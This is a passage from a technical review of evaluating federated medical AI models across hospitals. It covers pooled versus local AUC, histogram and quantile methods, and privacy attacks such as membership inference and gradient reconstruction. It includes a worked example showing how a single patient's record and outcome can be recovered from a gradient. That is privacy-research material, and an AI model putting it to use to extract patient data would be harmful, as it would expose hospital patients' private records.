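This method trains each model on data from all hospitals but one, whereas each local model in the cross-site matrix comes from a single hospital. It also takes more computation, since ten hospitals need ten federated training runs. And it creates extra models to protect, because anyone who holds both the full model and the one trained without hospital A can compare them to study what A's patients contributed.

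Burkhart and colleagues trained federated models on data from two of three health systems and tested them on the third. When the third had few patients to train on, the federated model usually outperformed one trained only on local data. Local models matched it with roughly 3,000 training examples, though the number varied by site and measure.

However, the separation was incomplete. The researchers had used Beth Israel's training data to choose the model's vocabulary of events and the cut-offs for laboratory values, so the hospital influenced even the model that was supposed to exclude it. They also fitted the final classifiers locally, which is a second complication. A strict test would leave the hospital out of every step, including data preparation and the choice of model.

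A simpler approach is to set aside some hospitals for testing from the start. In *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* (2021), researchers trained a model at three Hong Kong hospitals and tested it on four outside datasets from mainland China and Germany. The whole study had only 132 patients, about 19 per centre, which is too few to show much about any one centre. EXAM also had independent test sites. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021) report that at the largest of these, the model predicted ventilation or death within 24 hours with a sensitivity of 0.950 and a specificity of 0.882. FeTS ran a much broader test of the same kind, at 24 new sites.

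Testing on unseen hospitals can also catch a model that has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026), the plan for a 2027 competition run on NVIDIA FLARE, asks entrants to distinguish two types of brain tumour when the type is closely tied to the hospital. If one hospital supplies mostly gliomas and another mostly meningiomas, a model could score well on the combined patients by telling the scanners apart, but it would do much worse within each hospital.

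### Real hospitals and simulated ones

Burkhart and colleagues say that most published work on federated learning in healthcare simulates the sites from one institution's data. For example, in *Feasibility of Fully Data-Driven Federated Learning on Large Observational Health Data*, Fridgeirsson and Reps split a Dutch database into five artificial sites and found that federated and pooled models had very similar AUCs. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues used a partitioned American hospital dataset and synthetic patients, while a deployment at real hospitals was still under way. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works, but they reveal much less about how performance varies between hospitals, because the artificial sites share one source of records.

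Some tests that use real hospital records only simulate the federation. Burkhart and colleagues brought the three systems' records together because they could not otherwise have compared federated with pooled training. FeTS also simulated federated training in a separate contest, which ran on one machine with scans grouped by hospital.

| Study | Sites | How it ran | What left the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
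| FeTS, model testing | 32 institutions | Testing at real sites | Scores for each patient, information about the data, log files and, later, some reference outlines |
| EXAM | 20 institutions | Training and testing at real sites | Model updates and test results |
| Intensive-care study | 3 health systems | Simulated federation on real systems' records | Patient records |
| Dutch database study | 5 artificial sites | Simulation on one machine | Nothing, as there were no separate sites |

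None of the three studies with real institutions reports an attack on its own models or results to see what they revealed about patients. The closest was EXAM, in which Flores and colleagues warn that an attacker might reconstruct training images from model updates. They tested a scheme in which each site sends only the largest 25 per cent of its weight changes, and the model performed about as well as before. But they did not measure how much an attacker could still recover, and the largest changes may well reveal the most.

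## Combining results from several hospitals into one figure

A federated test produces results for each hospital, but whoever commissioned it usually also wants one overall figure. For some measures, the coordinator can calculate the exact figure that pooled records would give, but it can't calculate a pooled AUC from the hospitals' individual AUCs. Even a correct pooled AUC may not be the figure a doctor needs.

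### Measures that add up exactly

Counts are easy to combine. If every hospital runs the same model at the same threshold, a patient is classed as a true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative regardless of which hospital holds the record. The coordinator can therefore add up the hospitals' counts and compute accuracy, sensitivity or specificity from the totals. The results are the same as they would be on a central test set.

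Calculating a rate across several hospitals requires adding their counts before dividing. Suppose two hospitals test 100 patients each. At one, the model flags 10 patients and 9 of them have the disease, so its precision (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) is 0.90. At the other, it flags 90 and 45 of them have the disease, so its precision is 0.50. The average of the two precisions is 0.70, but 54 of the 100 flagged patients have the disease, so the overall precision is 0.54.

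Federated learning software often averages results, weighting each site by its number of patients. In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) measured the error this can cause by dividing image, land-cover and solar-power datasets among four participants and comparing the weighted average with the figure calculated from all the data together. Accuracy matched exactly, but precision was off by up to 0.39, and R², which measures how well a model predicts a quantity such as power output, was off by up to 0.26. The errors were larger when the participants' results differed more. Some of the splits were deliberately lopsided, so 0.39 is probably close to a worst case.

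Stricker and colleagues also found that averaging hospitals' recall, another name for sensitivity, gives the correct combined figure, but this holds only for a multi-class version that equals accuracy. Averaging ordinary sensitivity requires weighting each hospital by its number of sick patients, and sending the counts is simpler.

Their remedy is to have sites send only quantities that add up, and to leave the final calculation to the coordinator. A quantity $M$ qualifies if its value for all patients is the sum of its values at the sites:

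$$M_{\text{all}} = \sum_k M_k$$

Some measures take an extra step. For R², each site has to measure variation around the overall mean, so the coordinator must first calculate that mean and send it to every site.

Measures of predicted risk can also be added up across sites. In *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, Schalk, Rehms and colleagues (2024) do this for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Each site sends its sum of squared differences and its number of patients. The paper also combines calibration curves, which compare predicted with observed risk. For each band of predicted risk, a site sends its number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks and the number who had the outcome.

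To test how a privacy rule affects an exact method, they divided 250 breast cancer patients among five artificial sites, and each site withheld any band with fewer than five patients. Only three of the ten bands were complete. The Brier score still matched the pooled value, but the combined calibration curve did not show signs of overprediction that were visible in the pooled data.

### Why AUC doesn't add up

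AUC is the share of positive-negative patient pairs in which the model gives the positive patient the higher score, and a hospital can check only the pairs for which it holds both patients' records. Suppose site A has positive patients with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and negative patients with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, while site B has positives at 0.5 and 0.4 and negatives at 0.3 and 0.2. The model orders all four pairs correctly at each site, but only 12 of the 16 pairs when the two sites' patients are pooled.

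| | Negatives at A (0.7, 0.6) | Negatives at B (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at A (0.9, 0.8) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Positives at B (0.5, 0.4) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The model ranks patients perfectly at each site, so both local AUCs are 1. But every positive patient at site B scores below every negative patient at site A. The pooled AUC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75, which cannot be obtained from any weighted average of the local AUCs.

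In general, let $C_{jk}$ be the number of correctly ordered pairs with the positive patient at site $j$ and the negative one at site $k$. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives overall,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_j \sum_k C_{jk}$$

The local AUCs cover only the terms where $j = k$, which compare patients within the same hospital. With ten hospitals of equal size and equal disease rates, those terms account for 10 per cent of the pairs. The other 90 per cent compare patients from different hospitals, which no hospital can do alone.

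### Which AUC a hospital needs

A doctor at site A deciding which of A's patients to treat first should look at A's local AUC, which is 1. A threshold of 0.75 perfectly separates A's sick patients from its healthy ones, and a threshold of 0.35 does the same for B's patients.

The pooled AUC is the right figure for anyone who ranks patients from both hospitals on one list, such as a regional programme with a single scanner. It should also concern a company that ships its model with one fixed threshold. Each decision would still be made inside one hospital, but in the example any single threshold misclassifies at least two of the eight patients.

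van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that comparisons within hospitals matter most when a model supports decisions within hospitals. They tested a model that predicts death after traumatic brain injury on 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. Their measure was the c-index, which equals AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and also handles survival times. It was 0.80 for all patients together.

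Averaging the centres' own figures gave anything from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the weights. Equal weights gave the lowest value. Weighting centres by the precision of their estimates gave the highest, partly because one centre's estimate had a surprisingly small margin of error for its size. Van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects average, which allows for real differences between centres and gave a mean of 0.77, with a likely range of 0.60 to 0.95 for another centre. That range is probably more useful than any of the averages to a hospital considering the model.

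A pooled AUC can also greatly overstate a model's performance. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's, but 0.931 on the two sets combined.

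Pooling X-rays from different hospitals can inflate a model's AUC when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. In the data Zech and colleagues used, 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. About 73 per cent of the positive-negative pairs in the full dataset matched a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which a neural network could do for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained model scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

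A pooled figure can hide failures at individual sites even when it is close to the average across sites. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, tested models that look for autism in brain scans from 17 sites. One model had a pooled AUC of 0.648 and a site average of 0.653, but it did worse than chance at two sites.

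Pooling is especially awkward in leave-silo-out testing, because each hospital's scores come from a different model. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* reports such a test on 328 dialysis patients at four centres. The pooled AUC was 0.601, lower than the AUC at three of the four centres. An AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, and some of the pooled pairs compare one model's score for a patient with a medication discrepancy to another model's score for a patient without one. The centres' separate results are therefore easier to interpret.

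| Test | AUC at each hospital | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia, 2 hospital systems | 0.805, 0.733 | 0.931 |
| Autism, 17 sites | Average 0.653 | 0.648 |
| Dialysis, 4 centres | 0.628, 0.789, 0.462, 0.773 | 0.601 |

### Score histograms

Score histograms let a coordinator estimate the pooled AUC from counts alone. The sites divide the range of possible scores into the same bins, and each counts its positive and negative patients in every bin. The coordinator adds up the counts and rebuilds the ROC curve from the totals. Graham Cormode and Igor Markov developed this approach for federated testing in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*.

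With four bins, the two sites in the example would send these counts (a score of exactly 0.5 goes in the higher bin):

| Score | A: positive | A: negative | B: positive | B: negative | Total positive | Total negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

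If a positive patient is in a higher bin than a negative one, the coordinator knows that the model ordered the pair correctly. If they share a bin, it can't tell, so it counts the pair as half. Number the bins from low to high, with $p_i$ positives and $n_i$ negatives in bin $i$:

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{PN}\sum_i p_i\left(\sum_{j<i} n_j + \frac{n_i}{2}\right)$$

The two positives in the top bin rank above all four negatives, which gives 8 pairs. A positive and a negative in the same bin count as half a pair. The positive in the next bin ranks above two negatives and shares its bin with the other two, which gives 3. The last positive ranks above one negative and shares its bin with another, which gives 1.5. The estimate is 12.5/16, or 0.78, against a true value of 0.75. Ten bins of width 0.1 would give exactly 0.75, because no positive would share a bin with a negative.

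This is Baykara and colleagues' formula for AUC in another form, with counts of patients between neighbouring thresholds instead of above each one.

The error can come only from pairs that share a bin. If the positives and the negatives are each spread evenly across $B$ bins, one pair in $B$ shares a bin. Counting such a pair as half is wrong by at most a half, so the AUC is off by at most $1/(2B)$. Fifty bins therefore keep the error within 0.01. Cormode and Markov prove that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/B^2$, when the numbers of positives and negatives change smoothly with the score. About 100 bins then reduce it to around 0.0001. Cormode and Markov saw the same pattern when they ran tests on three public datasets with 600,000 to a million rows each.

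To fill bins evenly, the coordinator needs a rough estimate of the score distribution, which it can get from a first, finer histogram. For medical scores that take only a few values, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, using one bin per value gives an exact AUC, because pairs in the same bin are true ties, which count as half.

The same histogram lets the coordinator choose a threshold after the test. Sensitivity, precision and accuracy are exact if the threshold falls on the edge of a bin and approximate otherwise.

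The totals are the same however the patients are spread across the hospitals. Cormode and Markov present this as a strength, since uneven data cause problems in much of federated learning. It also means that a coordinator who sees only the totals, as with secure aggregation, can't tell that the model in the example ranked patients perfectly at each hospital.

Sites can fix this by also sending the number of pairs of their own patients that were compared and the number of those pairs that the model ordered correctly. Both counts can be added exactly across sites, and in the example each totals 8. The coordinator would then have a within-hospital AUC of 1 alongside the pooled estimate. Large hospitals dominate the within-hospital average because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patients.

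### Xu and Cormode's quantile method

Xu and Cormode (2026), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, extend the histogram approach to whole curves. They rebuild the ROC curve and the precision-recall (PR) curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. Their method relies on quantiles, the scores below which a given share of patients fall. The median, for instance, has half the patients below it. It works like this:

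1. Each site runs the model and separates the prediction scores of its positive and negative patients.
2. For each group it builds a histogram with very narrow bins of equal width, then sends both histograms.
3. The coordinator adds up the sites' histograms, ideally under secure aggregation so that it sees only the totals.
4. From the totals it reads off $Q$ evenly spaced quantiles for the positives and another $Q$ for the negatives.
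5. It draws a smooth, never-decreasing curve through each set. This gives $G^+(s)$ and $G^-(s)$, the estimated shares of positives and negatives with scores of $s$ or lower.
6. For any threshold $s$, it calculates the true positive rate as $1 - G^+(s)$ and the false positive rate as $1 - G^-(s)$. The precision follows from these two rates and the numbers of patients in each group.

Quantiles place more thresholds where more patients' scores fall. If most healthy patients score below 0.1, nine-tenths of evenly spaced thresholds would cover only the few who score higher. Barczewski, Mawass and Ramon (2025) use evenly spaced thresholds in *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions*. Xu and Cormode compared that method with their own and found theirs more accurate in most tests, though evenly spaced thresholds were sometimes more accurate when there were fewer than 100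 of them.

Xu and Cormode measure error as the area between the true curve and the estimated one. For the ROC curve, with $T(f)$ the true positive rate at a false positive rate of $f$, this is

$$\text{Area error} = \int_0^1 \left|T(f) - \hat{T}(f)\right| df$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the estimate. This is stricter than comparing AUCs, because an estimated curve that runs too high in one place and too low in another can still have the right area underneath. A small area error guarantees a small error in AUC, but not the other way round.

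The area error for the ROC curve is provably at most of order $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of quantiles, so doubling $Q$ halves the limit. This is because the coordinator knows each curve exactly at the quantiles and can be wrong only between them, and each gap contains about $1/Q$ of the patients. If the quantiles themselves were exact, 101 for each group would keep the area error within 0.01.

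In practice the quantiles come from bins, so each may be off by up to the width of a bin. This is harmless unless many patients have nearly the same score, in which case a tiny shift moves a large share of them across the threshold. The proof therefore assumes that the scores are spread smoothly. For some constant $\ell$ that is not too large, and for any two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$|G(s_1) - G(s_2)| \le \ell\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

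must hold for both groups.

Real models often break this assumption. In one of the test datasets, 40 per cent of the negatives scored below 0.01, which would require an $\ell$ of at least 40. The method still worked well there, perhaps because the crowding affected only narrow ranges of scores. With about 100 quantiles, the area error was often close to 0.001 for ROC curves and below 0.01 for PR curves. Noise for differential privacy adds further error that more quantiles can't remove.

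None of the three datasets was medical, and the smallest had about 33,000 rows. But with a few hundred patients, chance makes an AUC uncertain by several hundredths, so an approximation error of 0.001 would hardly matter.

### Precision when the disease is rare

PR curves are harder to estimate when few patients have the disease. Suppose there are 100 sick patients and 10,000 healthy ones, and the model flags 80 of the sick. At a false positive rate of 0.010, it also flags 100 healthy patients, so its precision is 80/180, or 0.44. If the coordinator estimates that rate as 0.015, it will calculate 150 false alarms and a precision of 80/230, or 0.35. If there were 10,000 sick patients and the model flagged 8,000 of them, the same error would lower the precision only from 0.988 to 0.982.

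Xu and Cormode find that the area error for PR curves is at most about $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of quantiles, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, as long as there is at least one positive for every ten negatives. When positives are much rarer, the limit becomes about $1/(Qr)$, where $r$ is the number of positives per negative. At one positive per 100 negatives, the coordinator needs roughly 100 times as many quantiles to guarantee the same accuracy as with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

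Removing positives from the datasets mostly raised the error, as expected. When positives were extremely rare, the error was sometimes lower than expected, but only because the model had become so poor that its precision-recall curve was almost flat and close to zero, which made the curve easy to estimate.

### What the method costs to run

Xu and Cormode built their method into Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, and used secure aggregation. Sending the histograms took each site about 1.5 seconds and 450 megabytes of memory, and each site sent less than one megabyte. Using more bins made almost no difference, since most of the overhead came from Flower and the secure aggregation protocol. The measurements exclude set-up and key exchange, so a complete run would take longer.

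The messages are small because their size depends on the number of bins, not the number of patients. With 1,024 quantiles, a site sends at most about 8,000 whole numbers per histogram, or 32 kilobytes. This takes one round of messages, or up to four with secure aggregation.

The method assumes that every party follows the protocol, so it would not stop a hospital from making its own model look better by moving some healthy patients into lower bins. Xu and Cormode leave protection against this to future work.

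### Distributed ROC-GLM

Instead of rebuilding the curve from counts, Schalk and colleagues fit a formula to it. They wrote their method for DataSHIELD, software that lets researchers analyse data at several institutions and get back only summaries. It adapts an existing technique called ROC-GLM (GLM stands for generalized linear model), which assumes that the ROC curve has the form

$$\text{ROC}(t) = \Phi\left(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2\,\Phi^{-1}(t)\right)$$

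Here $t$ is the false positive rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The curve depends only on two numbers, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and the AUC is $\Phi\left(\gamma_1/\sqrt{1+\gamma_2^2}\right)$. The form is exact if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions and approximate otherwise.

The sites and the coordinator fit the curve together:

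1. Each site adds random noise to the prediction scores of its negative patients and sends the noisy scores to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator pools them, estimates what share of all negatives score above any given value, and sends this estimate to the sites.
3. Each site uses the estimate to work out which of its positive patients the model would flag at each of a range of false positive rates.
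4. The coordinator proposes values for $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Each site replies with two numbers showing which way to adjust them and a two-by-two table, the Fisher information, that helps set the size of the adjustment.
5. The coordinator adds up the replies and adjusts its values, and they repeat the exchange until the fit stops improving.

In step 4, each site replies with sums over its patients, so the replies add up exactly across sites. Step 1 instead sends one number per patient. To get a confidence interval, the sites also have to send noisy scores for their positive patients, so noise is the main protection for these scores.

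The noise follows a normal distribution. Its size depends on the model's differential-privacy sensitivity (how much its output can change between neighbouring inputs), the privacy budget ε, and δ, a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. In the breast cancer test, the sensitivity was 0.178, and Schalk and colleagues chose an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.01. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, on scores between 0 and 1. This protection is weak, and the δ is above their own recommended limit of one divided by the number of data points, which is 0.004 for 250 patients.

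In simulations with five sites and 10,000 artificial datasets per setting, the target was an AUC within 0.01 of the pooled value. Without noise, the average error met this target except when the true AUC was between 0.95 and 0.975. With noise, the result depended heavily on the model. For a model with a sensitivity of 0.01, an ε of 0.5 was enough for reliable estimates. At a sensitivity of 0.3, ε had to be raised to 10, which gives very little formal protection.

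On the breast cancer data, the method gave an AUC of 0.697 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.615 to 0.769), while the pooled data gave 0.679 (0.598 to 0.751). The difference of 0.018 changed the conclusion. Schalk and colleagues had set out to test whether the model's AUC was above 0.6, and only the distributed interval was entirely above that value. They advise using the method with caution and not as a black box.

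ROC-GLM offers features that the histogram methods above lack, such as a confidence interval and a way to estimate separate curves for subgroups of patients. For the AUC alone, histograms look like the better choice, since they need no assumption about the curve's shape and no patient's score has to leave the hospital. It may also be possible to combine the two, because the coordinator uses the noisy scores in step 1 only to estimate how the negatives' scores are distributed, and a summed histogram would give nearly the same estimate.

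## What a shared model reveals about its training patients

Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions fit the patients in the training data. Each record changes the weights slightly, and most of these changes resemble thousands of others and leave no trace of the individual patient. But a patient with an unusual combination of findings may change the weights in a way that no other patient does, and a large network has enough weights to fit that patient almost individually. The trained model then tends to be slightly more confident about patients in its training data than about similar patients outside it, and an attacker can look for this difference.

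Careful training reduces this effect but probably can't remove it. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory that, when data include many rare cases, a model has to fit individual ones to reach the best possible accuracy on new patients.

### Three attacks and what each needs

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker learns | Where it applies |
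|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A person's record, and a finished model or access to its predictions | Whether the record was in the training data | Any finished model |
| Gradient reconstruction | One site's model update and the model it started from | An approximate copy of the records behind the update | Federated training |
| Extraction | A finished model that generates text, images or sequences of events | Pieces of training records | Finished generative models |

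In cross-site evaluation, hospital B receives hospital A's finished local model. B can try membership inference on it, and also extraction if the model is generative. A model that only outputs a risk score can't output a patient's notes. B doesn't receive the updates that A sent during training, so it can't directly attempt gradient reconstruction. The coordinator can, unless secure aggregation hides each update in a sum.

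B may still be able to work out something similar. If A's local model comes from the last round of federated training and B kept the global model that started the round, B can subtract the global model from A's to get the total change made by A's training. That change usually combines many training steps and all of A's training patients, so reconstructing a record from it is much harder than from a single gradient.

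Learning that someone's record was used to train a model can reveal their diagnosis, for example if the training data includes only HIV-positive patients. If the model is one hospital's local model, it also reveals that they were a patient at that hospital, whereas the global model reveals only that they were a patient at one of the training hospitals.

Attackers can also try to identify whole groups of patients in the training data. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies which public patient cohorts were used to train LORIS, a logistic regression model for cancer patients. According to the paper, a cohort may correspond to a small study, a rare cancer subtype or one institution. Cross-site evaluation already labels each local model with its hospital's name, so the attack would add little there.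 It could matter for a global model whose contributors want to stay anonymous.

### Recovering one patient from a gradient

The principle of gradient reconstruction is easiest to see in logistic regression, which is a network with a single linear layer and one output. The model multiplies the patient's features $x$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$:

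$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. With the usual training loss $L$, the gradients for one patient are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y$$

The weight gradient is the patient's record multiplied by a single number, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record exactly.

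If a 62-year-old smoker with a creatinine level of 1.4 died after the model had predicted a risk of 0.3, $p - y$ is −0.7, so the site sends a weight gradient of (−43.4, −0.98, −0.7) and a bias gradient of −0.7. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 62, 1.4 and 1, where 1 means a smoker. The minus sign also reveals the death, because $p - y$ is negative only when $y$ is 1. If the site instead sends its updated weights after one ordinary training step, the attacker can subtract the old weights and do the same division, since the step size cancels out.

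Larger networks have the same weakness if their first layer is linear and connects every input to every output. Each row of that layer's weight gradient is again a multiple of the patient's record.

The simple division no longer works when the gradient includes a second patient. Suppose the site averages the gradient above with that of a 40-year-old non-smoker who had a creatinine level of 0.9, a predicted risk of 0.2, and survived. The division now gives an age of 70.8, a creatinine level of 1.6 and a smoking value of 1.4, which match neither patient. The number of patients behind each gradient, called the batch size, therefore strongly affects how easily a patient's values can be recovered.

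A finished logistic regression model can expose a record in a similar way, but only to an attacker who has the model and every other training record. If training has fully converged without any penalty on the weights, the patients' gradients add up to zero. The attacker can therefore add up the known gradients, reverse the sign to get the missing record's gradient, and divide as before. Hospitals rarely face such an attacker, but the example shows that a simple, transparent model is not necessarily private.

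### Reconstructing images

Division doesn't work for most deep image networks, so the attacker searches for an image that would produce the same gradient:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient that the model would produce for this image.
3. Compare it with the gradient the site sent.
4. Adjust the image to bring the two closer, and repeat thousands of times.

In symbols, if $g$ is the site's gradient and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients, the attacker looks for

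$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; d\left(\nabla L(x, y),\, g\right)$$

Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and demonstrated it on small, simple networks such as LeNet. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared the gradients' directions and added a penalty for noisy-looking images. These changes let them reconstruct higher-resolution pictures from ResNets, a more modern kind of network. Later researchers extended the attacks to large batches, to information accumulated over many training rounds, and to text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

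Attacks on current image models have been much less successful. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested what an honest-but-curious coordinator could recover under conditions that strongly favoured the attack. Each gradient came from a single image, the attacker knew the correct label, and the researchers switched off dropout, a source of randomness in training. They attacked five modern networks at a standard resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T gave a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure. Two others revealed faint overall colour, and the remaining two gave almost pure noise.

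They also attacked three models that locate objects in pictures. All three resisted when the site calculated its gradients in the normal training mode, but YOLOv8-nano revealed faint shapes when the site used settings meant for testing. A small design change, reordering the operations inside a ResNet, was enough to make a successful attack fail. Images were easy to reconstruct from versions of Swin-T and its successor adapted for 32 × 32 images, even when the attack started from pure noise.

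These results are good evidence that not every gradient reveals the image it was computed from. But Valadi and colleagues tested everyday photographs, not medical images, and excluded attackers who already know what the images should look like. They acknowledge that such attackers can be considerably stronger. An earlier attack, GradViT, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers, a type of network that resisted attack in Valadi and colleagues' tests.

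Valadi and colleagues argue that a coordinator may lack this background knowledge. That seems optimistic in medicine, because large collections of chest X-rays are public. In swarm learning, the hospital that combines everyone's updates also has images of its own patients. Still, an attacker who fills in gaps from other X-rays may get a convincing picture that isn't the patient's. When Valadi and colleagues started their attack from a noisy copy of the true image, the results from the resistant models were only about as good as that copy, which suggests that the models' gradients added little information.

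Other researchers take the threat to medical images seriously enough to build defences against it. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) tested one on several types of medical image in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*. A malicious coordinator is more dangerous than a curious one because it can insert a layer designed to make inputs easy to recover. Hospitals that inspect the model may notice the change.

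The reassuring results may not apply to tables of clinical data either, where the one-layer arithmetic works best. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. The providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues present this as a consequence of poorly understood risk, and say the regulator now looks more favourably on federated learning projects that assess their risks properly.

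### How membership inference works

Membership inference needs only a finished model. In Shokri and colleagues' 2017 version, the attacker trains "shadow models" on known records and learns from them how a model's confidence differs between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that small hospital cohorts often produce models that memorise heavily. A local model may therefore expose its patients more than a global model trained at ten hospitals.

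Newer attacks judge each record separately, since a model may be confident about an easy case whether or not it was in the training data. The attacker trains some reference models with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target model's confidence resembles. If confidence follows a normal distribution in each group, the attack's AUC for that record is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

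where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence here is on the log-odds scale. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.92. If the means are 1.2 and 1, it is 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Average AUC can be a misleading measure of an attack when the attacker needs to be right about particular people. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) stresses the share of members an attack finds while wrongly accusing very few non-members. Suppose an attacker has records of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attack that finds 3 per cent of members correctly identifies 30 people and wrongly accuses 99.

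### Tests on clinical data

Knolle and colleagues ran the broadest test on clinical data, using seven datasets of X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell from a model's predictions whether it had been trained on a given patient's data. Most models had about 1.5 million weights, and the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting.

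Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. Larger models put many more patients at risk. In the skin dataset, no patients had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a large vision transformer. These images came from online atlases without patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient. The larger model was also much better at diagnosis. The researchers found the same trend in chest X-rays from Stanford, though the attacks were generally less successful.

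Some patients in the emergency department data remained highly exposed even when the attacker lacked their complete record and knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

In these tests, the attacker has excellent reference models trained on the same pool of patients. Another hospital would usually have to train them on its own patients, which should weaken the attack. Knolle and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack on two public chest X-ray models, using one ready-made reference model from a third dataset. It achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Even these figures may overstate how well the attack detects membership, because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. Zech and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise a hospital from an X-ray, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart.

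In another respect, cross-site evaluation gives an attacker more access than these tests did. Knolle and colleagues let the attacker see only the model's predictions. They say that access to the weights is a larger threat, but leave it out because a careful deployment wouldn't allow it. A hospital that receives another hospital's local model has the weights and can query the model without anyone noticing. Federated learning doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack targets the finished model.

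A hospital can reduce the risk by choosing how it trains. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on top of existing image models whose weights stayed fixed. The table shows their results for Stanford chest X-rays with one of these models, RAD-DINO. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
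|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Neural network, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Neural network, 30 epochs | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

The extra 25 epochs made the model reveal far more about its training patients without improving its diagnoses. (The five-epoch figures come from a single run, and the others are averages of three.) But with a different image model and X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, stopping after five epochs lowered the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. The attacker was again strong, with 199 other models trained on random halves of the same patients.

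Askari and Golnari also question how to score a patient who has several images. Knolle and colleagues score each patient by their most revealing image, on the grounds that exposing one record exposes the patient. But an attacker with one image may not have the most revealing one. This method also makes patients with many images look more vulnerable, partly because they have more chances of a high score. Chance alone can't explain the highest scores, however. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, 99 per cent of patients scored below about 0.61.

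### Which patients are most exposed

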